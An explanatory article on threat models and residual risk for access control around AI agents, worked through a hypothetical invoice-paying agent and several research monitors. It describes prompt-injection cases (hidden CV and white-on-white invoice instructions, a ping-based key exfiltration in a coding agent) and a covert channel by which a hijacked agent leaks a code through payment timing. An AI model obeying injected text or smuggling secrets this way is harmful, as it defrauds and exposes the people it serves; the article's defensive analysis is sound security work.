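# Threat models and residual-risk statements for AI agent access control

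## What do access control, a threat model and residual risk mean for an AI agent?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read or change what. On an office network, it takes the form of accounts, passwords and file permissions. Companies now also connect language models to their email, databases and payment systems, and such a model can read a message and act on it before any employee sees it. Access rules therefore have to cover the model as well as the staff. No set of rules stops every attack, so whoever runs the system has to know which attacks remain possible and decide whether to accept them.

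### How an agent works, and how text can hijack it

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data or change things in the world. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, defines the term in much the same way in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), though it acknowledges that there is no settled definition.

The model itself produces only text. A developer gives it descriptions of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software around it runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Each such request, for example to look up an order or send an email, is a tool call. According to the programmer Simon Willison, most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful of these run code. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks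 on agents, describes the process as a loop in which the agent plans a step, selects a tool, executes the call and updates the state from which the next step starts. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the emails that the tools return all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model may obey, because nothing in the way it works marks the CV as material to judge and the recruiter's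 text as instructions to follow. Placing text in content an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It can do more harm when the agent has tools. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from a stranger directs an email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agent hijacking as the latest form of a problem that arises whenever a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In an earlier form, an attacker could type a database command into a field on a web page, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sets the structure of the query first and inserts the visitor's text afterwards, so the database can treat that text only as a value. This fix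 needs a language with a strict grammar, in which software can tell a command from a value. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it does not carry over to agents because ordinary language has no such grammar.

Developers can wrap outside text in delimiters, label it as untrusted, or train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, labels and warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

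Researchers disagree about how firm the limit is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, makes the strongest claim. It offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it applies only under those assumptions, and it would still allow a defence that failed once in a million attempts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. David C sees "a good chance" that no one will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. The disagreement hardly matters for the design of an agent, because nobody can currently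 guarantee that a model will disregard an attacker's text, so the limits on what the agent can do have to be enforced outside the model.

### The policy and the reference monitor

An access-control policy is the set of rules that decides which tool calls an agent may make, for whom and on what data. NIST's *Access Control Policy and Implementation Guides* separate the policy from the mechanism that enforces it. For instance, the policy might require that only the finance team approve a new supplier, and the mechanism applies that requirement to each request. A rule written only into an agent's system prompt has no such mechanism behind it. The model reads the rule alongside other text, and an attacker's text can compete with it. In guidance for companies, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the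 model is never the control", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

The standard account of what an access control mechanism must be like comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people could write and run their own programs, and the panel assumed that one of them might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is easiest to picture as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells.

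Anderson set three requirements for the working version of such a monitor:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch the protection off.
- The system must always invoke it. A program that may skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

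A commercial system of the day, the GCOS III operating system on a HIS 635 machine, failed this test. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran, even when the system was working for a user. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

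For an agent, the monitor sits between the model and the tools. When the model proposes a call, the monitor checks the tool, the details of the request and the user against the policy, then passes the call on or refuses it. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend default-deny, which means the monitor refuses anything that no rule expressly permits. Anderson's requirements carry over with little change. An agent that can also run shell commands might use them to reach a payment system, so the monitor has to cover that route too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows for several checkpoints, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they catch every security-relevant action before it happens. The agent must not be able to edit the policy. The monitor must also be small enough to test completely, which rules out using a second language model. The Frontier Model Forum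 accepts classifiers that flag suspicious text as a complement. It counts them as probabilistic controls because they reduce the attacker's success rate but guarantee nothing about any particular attempt.

Even a flawless monitor enforces only the policy it is given, so it will allow an attack that the policy mistakenly permits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at one time required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but let the command "ping" run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attack could exploit this exception. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys on the developer's machine and then "ping" an address that contained them. Before contacting an address, the computer looks it up through a directory server, and that query carried the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

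### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads a shared mailbox that anyone can email, picks out the invoices, matches each one to an order in the company's records and requests payment. A reference monitor checks the agent's tool calls against four rules.

| Tool call | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read email | The shared mailbox only |
| Look up an order | Reading only, no changes |
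| Pay an invoice | Only to a bank account on the approved supplier list, and at most €50,000 a day in total |
| Change the supplier list | Only after approval by one of five named employees |

The table does not include matching invoices to orders. The agent does the matching and the monitor does not repeat it, so the company cannot rely on the result when someone has written an invoice to deceive the model.

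To judge whether these rules are good enough, the company needs a threat model, which describes what it wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and what it assumes to work. NIST defines *threat modeling* more abstractly, as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system or a piece of data. The company wants to protect its money, and therefore also the supplier list, because whoever controls the list controls where the money can go. The attackers include anyone able to send an email. Dehghantanha also counts insiders, people who tamper with the software an agent depends on, and criminals who have taken over a service the agent relies on, such as an email account. To be safe, the company should assume that anyone who can put text in front of the model can choose its tool calls. David C accordingly puts the impact of an injection at the worst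 that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Finally, the company assumes that the monitor works, that nobody can edit the list without its knowledge, that the person who approves a change is the employee whose account the approval comes from, and that this employee judges correctly.

The trusted base consists of the components and people whose failure would break the policy's guarantee. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry covers only the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms within a computer system. That is too narrow for the invoice agent, because a single employee's approval is enough to change the list. A deceived employee can defeat the payment rule as thoroughly as a bug in the monitor can, so all five belong in the trusted base.

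Sources disagree on whether the model belongs there too. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and the system prompt because compromising them undermines the system's security, yet also treats the model as untrusted and assumes that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. These two positions are hard to reconcile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out and asks for a security argument that holds whatever the model does. The invoice agent's payment rule meets that standard because the monitor applies it to every payment request, regardless of how the model came to make it.

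NIST's *residual risk* entry defines residual risk as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". This includes attacks that no measure was meant to stop, as well as the chance that a measure fails or one of the assumptions turns out to be false. David C asks security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes, and adds that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

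### Two invoices and two changes of bank details

A packaging supplier emails an invoice for €8,400. The agent reads it, checks that the goods and price match the order, and requests a payment of €8,400 to the account on the invoice. The monitor finds that account on the list and adds the payment to the €21,000 the company has already spent that day. The total of €29,400 is within the limit, so the monitor releases the payment. The monitor keeps the running total itself because an attacker who controlled the agent could otherwise get around the limit by reporting a lower figure.

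A second invoice arrives the next day in the supplier's name, also for €8,400. It quotes an order that is still open but gives a different bank account. The attacker has added a line for the agent, in white type on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance team has cleared the payment. Suppose the injection works completely and the agent requests the transfer. The monitor refuses because the account is not on the list. It does not read the email or need to recognise the fraud. Under the definitions in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this is not a security violation, because the system blocked the prohibited action before execution. The attacker's text can still make the agent file a request to add the new account to the list, but that request waits for one of the five employees.

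An attacker who gets into one of the five accounts can approve the request. Suppose one of the five employees types her password into a fake sign-in page. The attacker signs in as her, opens the request and approves it. The monitor confirms that the approval came from one of the five accounts, and the list changes. The attacker sends the false invoice again, and this time the money goes out. Anderson noted this limit in 1972, writing that the reference monitor assumes the system has correctly identified every user at all times. The study's second volume leaves defence against impostors to a separate mechanism that limits who can get onto the system, and Anderson calls that mechanism necessary but not sufficient by itself.

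An attacker without a stolen account can instead write a more convincing email. It arrives on the supplier's letterhead, with the name of its real bookkeeper and a believable reason for changing banks. It contains no hidden text, and the agent files the request just as it would for an honest supplier. One of the five employees, signed in to her own account, reads the request, sees nothing odd and approves it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the human operator among the weak links of any secure system, since a person may misunderstand a permission prompt and let something malicious through. The Frontier Model Forum worries that people click through approval steps without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. But if the approval screen shows the employee only what the attacker wrote, even careful reading will not expose a good forgery. Because the approval is valid,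 the monitor allows the new account onto the list, and the company may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

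## How does a threat model sort risks into covered, assumed and open?

The stolen account and the forged letter both cost the company money, although the monitor applied its rules correctly. Whether the protection failed depends on what it was meant to guarantee, so a threat model has to include that guarantee in full.

### The conditional form of a guarantee

Security guarantees are conditional. Written out, one looks like this:

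*For every attacker in class A, if the assumptions H hold, then every action that the monitor lets through has property P.*

For the invoice agent, A contains everyone who can supply text that the model reads. The conditions in H are that nobody can alter the monitor and that no payment can reach the bank by another route. P requires that the receiving account is on the supplier list and that the day's payments total at most €50,000. This guarantee held in both frauds because the attacker's account was on the list by the time the money went out.

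The company cares about the list only because it wants its money to reach real suppliers. It can promise that outcome instead, but a stronger promise P needs more assumptions in H. The list must now be correct, which requires every approval to come from the employee whose account it is recorded under, and that employee to judge correctly. The monitor can't check either condition. A guarantee can therefore look stronger merely because its author has added assumptions, and a reader who compares two guarantees by P alone may prefer the one that relies more on assumptions.

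In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) state the conditions on their guarantee. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced. One rule blocks any email to an outside recipient if untrusted content influenced it and sensitive data went into it. They tested the rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, using a document that presented the theft of top-secret merger plans as a compliance audit. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, the plans never reached the attacker. Five trials is a small sample, but the rule doesn't depend on how the model responds to the document.

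FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives facts that accurately describe what happened. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing, because Datalog, FORGE's policy language, treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If nobody has labelled a file as sensitive, a rule against emailing sensitive data will not block an email that contains the file. This does not violate the guarantee, which assumes that the facts are accurate.

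Each possible loss can be sorted by comparing it with the conditional sentence. A risk is covered if the attacker belongs to A and the attack needs an action without property P, since a named control should then stop it as long as H holds. A risk is assumed if the attack works by making part of H false. A risk is open if the company has recognised it but the sentence leaves it out. The attacker may be outside A, the action may take a route that the company knows the monitor does not watch, or the action may have property P and still do harm. For example, a payment of €40,000 to a listed supplier breaks no rule, even if the goods never arrived.

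A fourth group contains the risks that nobody has thought of. Claude Code's exemption for the "ping" command was one of them until someone worked out that a ping could carry secret keys to an attacker. As soon as anyone writes such a risk down, it becomes covered, assumed or open, so nobody can inspect the fourth group or show that it is empty.

### Sorting step by step

The company can sort the risks in six steps, ideally in a meeting with the people who run the mailbox, the bank connection and the supplier list.

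1. List the assets. These are the money, the supplier list, the order records and the company's standing with its suppliers, which suffers if real invoices go unpaid.
2. List the attackers and what each can do. Anyone can send an email. A supplier on the list can send invoices to an agent that is able to pay them. Five employees can approve changes, and a database administrator can probably edit the list directly.
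3. Name the control for each threat. The answer has to be a specific check, such as the comparison of the receiving account with the list. "The monitor" or "staff awareness" is too vague for anyone to test.
4. List what each control relies on. The useful question is what would have to be false for the attack to succeed with the control switched on.
5. Give each assumption an owner, meaning a person who can keep the condition true and would notice if it stopped being true.
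6. Record everything else as open, with the reason why no control covers it and the largest loss it could cause. This includes any assumption for which the company could not find an owner.

The fourth step tends to restart the procedure. The payment rule relies on the list, so tampering with the list becomes a threat. The approval rule addresses that threat but relies on the sign-in system, so account theft becomes a threat too. This could go on forever, but it stops where the company decides to trust something without a further control. The list of assumptions records those decisions.

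One attack may also need several entries. A fraudster could change a supplier's bank details using hidden text, a stolen approver's account or a convincing letter, and the approval rule stops only the first. A team that writes one row for "invoice fraud" and puts the approval rule beside it will mark all three as covered.

### The Common Criteria security target

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of ordinary IT products, already contain a formal version of this exercise. ISO and IEC also publish them as ISO/IEC 15408. The fifth edition of the first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 text in May 2026. It revised the terminology and made corrections, but kept the same sequence of threats, policies, assumptions and objectives.

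The central document is the security target, which sets out what a particular product protects against and how. Everything around the product, including buildings, networks and staff, is its operational environment. The security target first defines the problem with three kinds of entry. A threat is a harmful action by someone or something against an asset, and the author can describe the attacker by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. An organisational security policy is a rule that the product or its environment must enforce, such as a national standard for passwords. An assumption is a condition that the environment must meet for the product to do its job.

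Suppose the invoice company wrote a security target that defines the product as the model, the tools and the monitor. One threat would be that someone who can email the mailbox gets the agent to pay an unlisted account. The rule that only five named employees may approve a new account would be an organisational policy. An assumption would be that each approval comes from the employee whose user account is attached to it.

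The objectives come next, in two sets. The first covers what the product itself must achieve, such as refusing any payment to an unlisted account, in the monitor's case, and the second covers what everyone else in the product's environment must achieve, such as the company protecting the five approvers' accounts against takeover. A rationale then connects the objectives to the threats, policies and assumptions in the problem. It contains a tracing, which lists the objectives that address each entry, and a justification, which is the argument that the objectives are enough. Every entry needs at least one objective, and every objective must address at least one entry. Assumptions may concern only the environment, so a manufacturer cannot assume that its own product works.

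The author then translates the product's objectives into standardised functional requirements, and adds assurance requirements that fix how evaluators will examine the product. Under the Common Criteria, if the product satisfies its requirements and the environment meets its objectives, there is assurance that the threats, policies and assumptions have all been addressed. H appears here as the environment's objectives, which are duties for someone else to carry out.

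Under the standard, a product can "counter" a threat by removing it, by making the attack harder, or by softening its effects with backups, insurance or timely detection. A claim that a product counters a threat therefore doesn't necessarily mean the threat is gone. The daily limit on the invoice agent would count as countering, although it lets up to €50,000 through.

The completeness check also covers only entries that someone has written down. The standard treats the problem definition as "axiomatic", so the evaluation does not examine how the list of threats was drawn up. Evaluators can confirm that every listed threat has an answer and still miss an important one that was never listed. According to the Common Criteria, the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of this definition. ISO/IEC also warn buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the security properties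 and methods it covered.

### How an assumption can hide a risk

During an evaluation, evaluators treat assumptions as true and do not test them. They may object to an unrealistic assumption, but they do not check whether a particular customer meets it. Whoever writes a security target can therefore deal with an awkward threat easily, by assuming that it is absent from the environment.

One example in the Common Criteria requires the environment to ensure that administrators "do not behave maliciously". A customer might write penalties into their contracts, but the evaluation does not check whether this works. According to the Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025), security targets typically assume that administrators follow the product's policies at all times, though the level of trust varies.

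Components from other companies can fall outside the evaluation in the same way. If the evidence needed to evaluate a component is unavailable, it becomes part of the environment, with an objective stating that it works as intended. A language model from an outside supplier could easily be treated this way. A security target that assumed the model ignores injected instructions would pass the tracing without protecting anyone. An alert evaluator would reject that assumption as unrealistic. The assumption that "approvers examine every change with care" is harder to object to, but could hide just as much risk.

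Suppose the invoice company assumes in its threat model that its approvers never lose control of their accounts and never approve a false request. Both frauds drop off its list of threats and the guarantee is valid, but the company can still lose as much money as before.

To catch this, the company can restate each assumption as a threat. "Approvers never approve a false request" becomes "someone persuades an approver to approve a false request", which a fraudster would try. The company can also check whether each assumption has an owner who can help keep it true. The assumption about stolen accounts has one, because the head of IT can require hardware keys for the five accounts and watch for strange sign-ins. Nobody can do the same for the approvers' judgement while the screen shows them only what the attacker wrote. The company should therefore remove that assumption from the list and record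 the forged letter as an open risk.

The assumptions behind a mathematical proof can also hide risks. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, which protects agents that operate a computer through its screen, command line or program interfaces. CSAgent checks each action against rules for the user's apparent purpose, so deleting a temporary file during a clean-up must meet different conditions from deleting a file the user has named. The paper's main theorem states that no unsafe operation will run.

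The proof divides functions into three classes. Normal functions, such as reading the system time, are safe by definition. Dangerous functions need the user's explicit authorisation, which the proof assumes implies safety. Conditional functions, such as sending an email, run only if they satisfy their policy, and a call that satisfies its policy is defined as safe. The theorem is sound on those terms, but in practice it depends on users authorising only safe actions and on policies capturing every condition that matters. Gong and colleagues admit that fully correct and complete policies are unrealistic, and compare writing them to writing software without bugs. When a policy is missing, CSAgent asks the user to decide or has the agent plan again. If the user decides, safety depends on the user authorising only safe actions.

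### Five threat models compared

Designers of agent controls differ in what they put into H. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that gives an agent permission to use particular resources, such as the calendar entries for June. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime, the software layer in which an agent runs, for agents that keep acquiring new skills and tools. This runtime separates what an agent can ask for from what it may do. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime that runs agents on a local machine and allows each tool call, denies it or asks for confirmation. The table compares these three with FORGE and CSAgent.

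| System | View of the agent | Trusted parts | Does it assume a correct policy? | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A, Sharma and Grossman | Untrusted and possibly malicious | The framework; the applications; the people who grant permissions | Yes | Choosing good permissions; whether a permitted action is the right one |
| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | Possibly adversarial, may attempt any action | The code that intercepts actions; the record of influences; the monitor | Yes, faithful to the user's intent | Unsafe actions that the policy permits; policies that let an agent alter the trusted parts |
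| Agent libOS, Zhang | An attacker may control the model's output | Runtime, host, operating system and storage; issuers of permissions; service providers within stated limits; the person who approves; the database administrator | In effect, since it trusts the issuers of permissions and the providers' registered policies | Changes to the model's plan; data that a trusted recipient passes on; irreversible effects; isolation at the level of the operating system's kernel |
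| Agentao, Jin and colleagues | Unreliable and open to manipulation, but not malicious | Host application, enforcement mechanism, operating system | It claims no formal guarantee and protects only as far as the host's policy allows | A compromised host or operating-system account; attacks on training; what an outside service does with an authorised request |
| CSAgent, Gong and colleagues | An unreliable model inside a benign framework | The user's instructions, the agent framework, the operating system, legitimate applications | Yes in the proof, though the authors call complete policies unrealistic | Attacks on training or deployment infrastructure; content safety |

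Whether an agent is malicious or only unreliable matters less when the monitor checks only the agent's actions. Sharma and Grossman handle accidental and malicious overreach identically because their check cannot distinguish the two and works without doing so. Jin and colleagues call the model only unreliable, but they expect attacks through documents, web pages and other agents, and they route every tool call through the same permission check.

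The choice does matter when the check needs the agent's cooperation. In CSAgent, the agent asks a separate service to validate each action before running it. A benign framework will always send this request, even if the model is confused, but a malicious one could skip it. CSAgent therefore depends on the assumption of a benign framework to meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.

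Calling an agent unreliable also encourages people to reason about its average behavior. Gong and colleagues argue that adding constraints makes a hallucinated action less likely to satisfy all of them. This is reasonable for random mistakes, but an attacker can search for a harmful action that satisfies every constraint.

All five systems run on an operating system that somebody administers. Agent libOS has a longer list of trusted parts because Zhang wrote more of them down, so the list's length doesn't show that the system is weaker than the others. The list includes the database administrator, who could alter the records of what an agent did. The paper also discloses an exception to its rule that every call to an outside provider must pass all the checks, which is that one read-only inspection of a code repository runs before the ordinary authorisation. A disclosed exception is much easier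 to deal with than a false claim of complete coverage.

AC4A relies more on the applications. Each application has to specify which permission a given call or page element requires. Sharma and Grossman consider this mapping their most significant practical limitation, since an error can let an unauthorised access through. Outsiders can write the mapping for a website, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but it may go out of date whenever the site changes its pages. The threat model assumes that applications map their resources accurately. When outsiders write the mapping, the company behind the application has made no such commitment, so somebody else has to take responsibility for the assumption.

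Assuming a correct policy has the largest effect on the guarantee, because the guarantee then covers only whether the agent's actions comply with the policy, not whether those actions are harmless. FORGE enforces bad rules as well as good ones. Palumbo and colleagues make whoever writes the rules separately responsible for their correctness. A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but with no formal guarantee, so the researchers check that every relevant instruction has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, adding FORGE's policy to a prompt-based defence cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The remaining 0.9% does not contradict the guarantee, since an attack can succeed through actions that the policy permits.

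AC4A gives an ordinary example of such a gap. A user grants write permission for one calendar date so that the agent can move an appointment. The permission stays in force until someone removes it, so the agent can later use it to delete a different appointment on the same date. The deletion does not violate the framework's guarantee, because every permission is still as the user set it.

Exclusions need the same scrutiny, because a failure can fall outside the threat model's scope. CSAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.18% to 1.97%. In the travel tests, 7.86% of attacks still succeeded, and Gong and colleagues classify these as content-safety problems, which their threat model excludes. That classification is consistent with their aims, but a company that deploys the system still has to record those attacks as open.

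No threat model lists every risk, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't. Protection against unlisted risks depends largely on what the monitor does when no rule applies. AC4A grants access only under an explicit permission, while FORGE leaves the default to whoever deploys it. Agentao refuses malformed calls and unknown tools, but its published procedure ends by allowing a known tool that matches no rule and needs no confirmation, so an unforeseen use of such a tool would go through. Refusing by default would stop that use without anyone having to predict it, which is a strong argument for default-deny that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

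### Eight threats to the invoice agent

The invoice company can now sort its own list. It starts from its goal that real suppliers receive the money it owes them and nobody else receives any.

| Threat | Group | What stops it, or why nothing does | Condition and its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent request a payment to an unlisted account | Covered | The monitor compares the account with the supplier list | Nobody can alter the monitor: head of IT |
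| A hijacked agent requests more than €50,000 in payments in one day | Covered | The monitor keeps its own total and refuses the excess | No payment reaches the bank by another route: head of IT |
| A hijacked agent tries to add an account to the list by itself | Covered | The monitor holds the change until one of the five employees approves it | The agent has no other way to write to the list: head of IT |
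| Someone edits the list in the database and bypasses the monitor | Assumption | Database permissions and change logs, which are not part of the policy | Nobody edits the list without the company's knowledge: the database administrator's manager |
| An attacker signs in as an approver and approves a false account | Assumption | The sign-in system, which is not part of the policy | Each approval comes from the employee whose account it carries: head of IT |
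| A forged letter persuades an approver | Open | The approver sees only what the sender wrote and has nothing to compare it with | None |
| A listed supplier sends an inflated invoice with hidden instructions to pay it | Open | The account is on the list, and the monitor does not compare the amount with the order | None |
| Hidden text makes the agent ignore genuine invoices | Open | The monitor can refuse a payment but cannot make the agent request one | None |

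The administrator's manager is responsible for the condition on the database because the administrator is one of the people who could break that condition. The threat of a stolen account counts as assumed only while the head of IT maintains the sign-in controls. If a company requires only a password to approve a new bank account, and nobody watches for strange sign-ins, the same threat is an open risk.

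The inflated invoice is the easiest entry to overlook because the payment rule seems to deal with invoice fraud. A dishonest supplier already has an account on the list, so hidden instructions can raise a bill of €8,400 to any amount within the daily limit. Over twenty working days, the company could lose up to €1 million this way if nobody noticed. It could close most of this gap by having the monitor compare each payment with the order itself. The inflated invoice would then be a covered risk, and the accuracy of the order records would become a new assumption that needs an owner.

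No such rule would help with the ignored invoices, because a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot cause one. The company would need something outside the policy, such as an alert when an invoice in the mailbox has gone unpaid for a week.

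## Which harms can an access-control policy rule out, and which can it not?

The ignored invoices are an example of a general limit. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out what a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a system and stops it. The result applies to firewalls, operating-system kernels and reference monitors, and writing better rules does not remove the limit.

### What a monitor can enforce

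A run is one sequence of actions from start to finish. A monitor has the run so far and the next proposed action, but no information about what the agent will do later or might have done otherwise. Schneider shows that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Later actions cannot repair a violation. A monitor can't let a breach pass in the hope that the agent will put it right, because the run may end first.
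- Every violation shows after a finite number of actions.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which state that some definite bad thing never happens. "No payment goes to an unlisted account" is a safety property because a breach is visible when the payment is requested.

"The agent eventually pays every genuine invoice" is not a safety property, because an agent that has ignored an invoice for a year could still pay it tomorrow. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it one, because an invoice still unpaid on day 31 violates the policy. A monitor that can only stop the agent still can't enforce the deadline, since stopping the agent doesn't get the invoice paid. A monitor that can also insert its own actions, such as an alert about unpaid invoices, can enforce somewhat more.

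A monitor's decisions can also depend on earlier actions. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file, and its monitor needs only two states. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything, and the first file read moves it to a second state that blocks every message. Monitors run in series enforce all their policies, so the company could add this rule without rewriting the payment rule.

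### Why secrecy needs a stand-in rule

Information-flow secrecy fails the first condition because whether an outsider can learn a secret from an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent would have behaved if the secret had been different.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing fixing which of these it chooses. This system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since both 0 and 1 can appear whatever the bit is. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which violates the policy. If the bit is 1 and the output is 1, either system could have produced the run, so a monitor with only this run cannot tell whether the system satisfies the policy.

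The invoice agent raises the same difficulty when a supplier asks about a late payment and the agent answers "next week". That answer reveals a cash shortage if the agent gives it only when the bank balance is low, but it reveals nothing about the company's finances if the agent gives it to everyone.

When a monitor cannot enforce a policy exactly, it can enforce a stricter rule that also refuses some harmless runs. For example, forbidding all messages after a file read keeps the file's contents out of messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. At the extreme, a monitor that refuses every action enforces any safety property but leaves the agent useless. The practical problem is to find a stricter rule that refuses as few harmless runs as possible.

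### Labels and their rules

Labels on data allow a finer rule. Each piece of data carries a secrecy label, which records who may read it, and an integrity level, which records how much the company trusts it. The monitor compares labels without having to interpret the contents.

The classic rules date from the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the rules for secrecy, and Kenneth Biba reversed them for integrity.

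| Label | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A program may not read data above its own secrecy level | It may not write to a place below its own secrecy level |
| Integrity | A program may not read data below its own integrity level | It may not change data above its own integrity level |

An agent that handles strangers' emails would immediately break the integrity rule against reading untrusted data. Designers therefore often let the agent read such data and then lower its integrity level, which limits what it may do next.

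Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this approach to tool calls. If text *x* has the permitted readers *R(x)* and text *y* has *R(y)*, only people in both groups may read something derived from the two:

*R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)*

A result that combines two texts counts as trusted only if both texts are trusted. Before a tool call, the monitor applies two rules. A message may go only to people who are permitted to read everything that went into it. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.

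Suppose a supplier emails to ask why its payment is late. The email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the supplier and Anna and Ben in finance. The agent then opens the order record, which is trusted and contains a private note about faulty goods. Anna, Ben and their colleague Carla may read that record. If the agent then drafts a reply, the draft is untrusted and its permitted readers are {Anna, Ben, supplier} ∩ {Anna, Ben, Carla} = {Anna, Ben}. The monitor lets the agent send the draft to Anna but not to the supplier. It would block that email to the supplier even if the draft never mentioned the faulty goods, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a model's output.

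The integrity rule also stops the agent from making a payment at this point, whatever the email said. This simple version of the rule blocks every injection meant to trigger a payment, but it blocks all legitimate payments too, because the invoice agent learns of each invoice from an untrusted email.

### Hidden channels

Labels follow data through messages and stored values, but an observer can also learn about the data from an agent's other effects. Butler Lampson described this as the confinement problem in 1973. A customer gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program won't pass it on. Even if the program is cut off from files and other programs, it may still send a bill, and the amount could encode some of the data. It can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can measure. Lampson called routes like this second one covert channels,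 because nobody designed them to carry information.

Suppose a hijacked invoice agent has learned a four-digit code and can pay a dishonest supplier at any of eight hours in the working day. By choosing the hour, the agent can send the supplier three bits of information per payment. A code with 10,000 possible values needs about 13.3 bits, so five payments are enough to reveal it, even though the policy allows each one. The company could hide the chosen hour by releasing all payments at noon, but the agent might still send a message through the order of payments or their reference numbers.

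Costa and colleagues promise a limited form of secrecy called explicit secrecy. It stops secret data from flowing directly into something an outsider can observe, but an outsider could still infer a secret from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The timing and size of network messages are outside their model. They rejected complete secrecy because it would essentially forbid any outward action after the agent had read a secret, much like Schneider's rule against sending messages. This compromise is sensible for long documents, which would take a very long time to leak through payment times, but it protects short secrets such as passwords less well.

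### Harm that breaks no rule

An agent can cause harm without breaking any rule in the policy, even when there is no attacker. Microsoft warns designers that an agent can do by mistake anything it can do for a user.

An access-control policy cannot ensure that an agent uses good judgement. In one of the tests by Costa and colleagues, a user asked a banking agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent had the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but hadn't opened the untrusted description of the transaction. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had not read any untrusted data. The same reasoning could lead an agent to change a customer's password because she had bought a car. A policy could require the agent to read the description first, but the agent could still misjudge the payment.

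A misleading summary can also pass every check. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, and one of the emails contains an instruction to write an empty summary. Costa and colleagues' design prevents the attacker from changing the recipient or adding another tool call, but the colleague can still receive an empty summary. A stricter rule could forbid sending untrusted text, but it would also block accurate summaries of outside emails.

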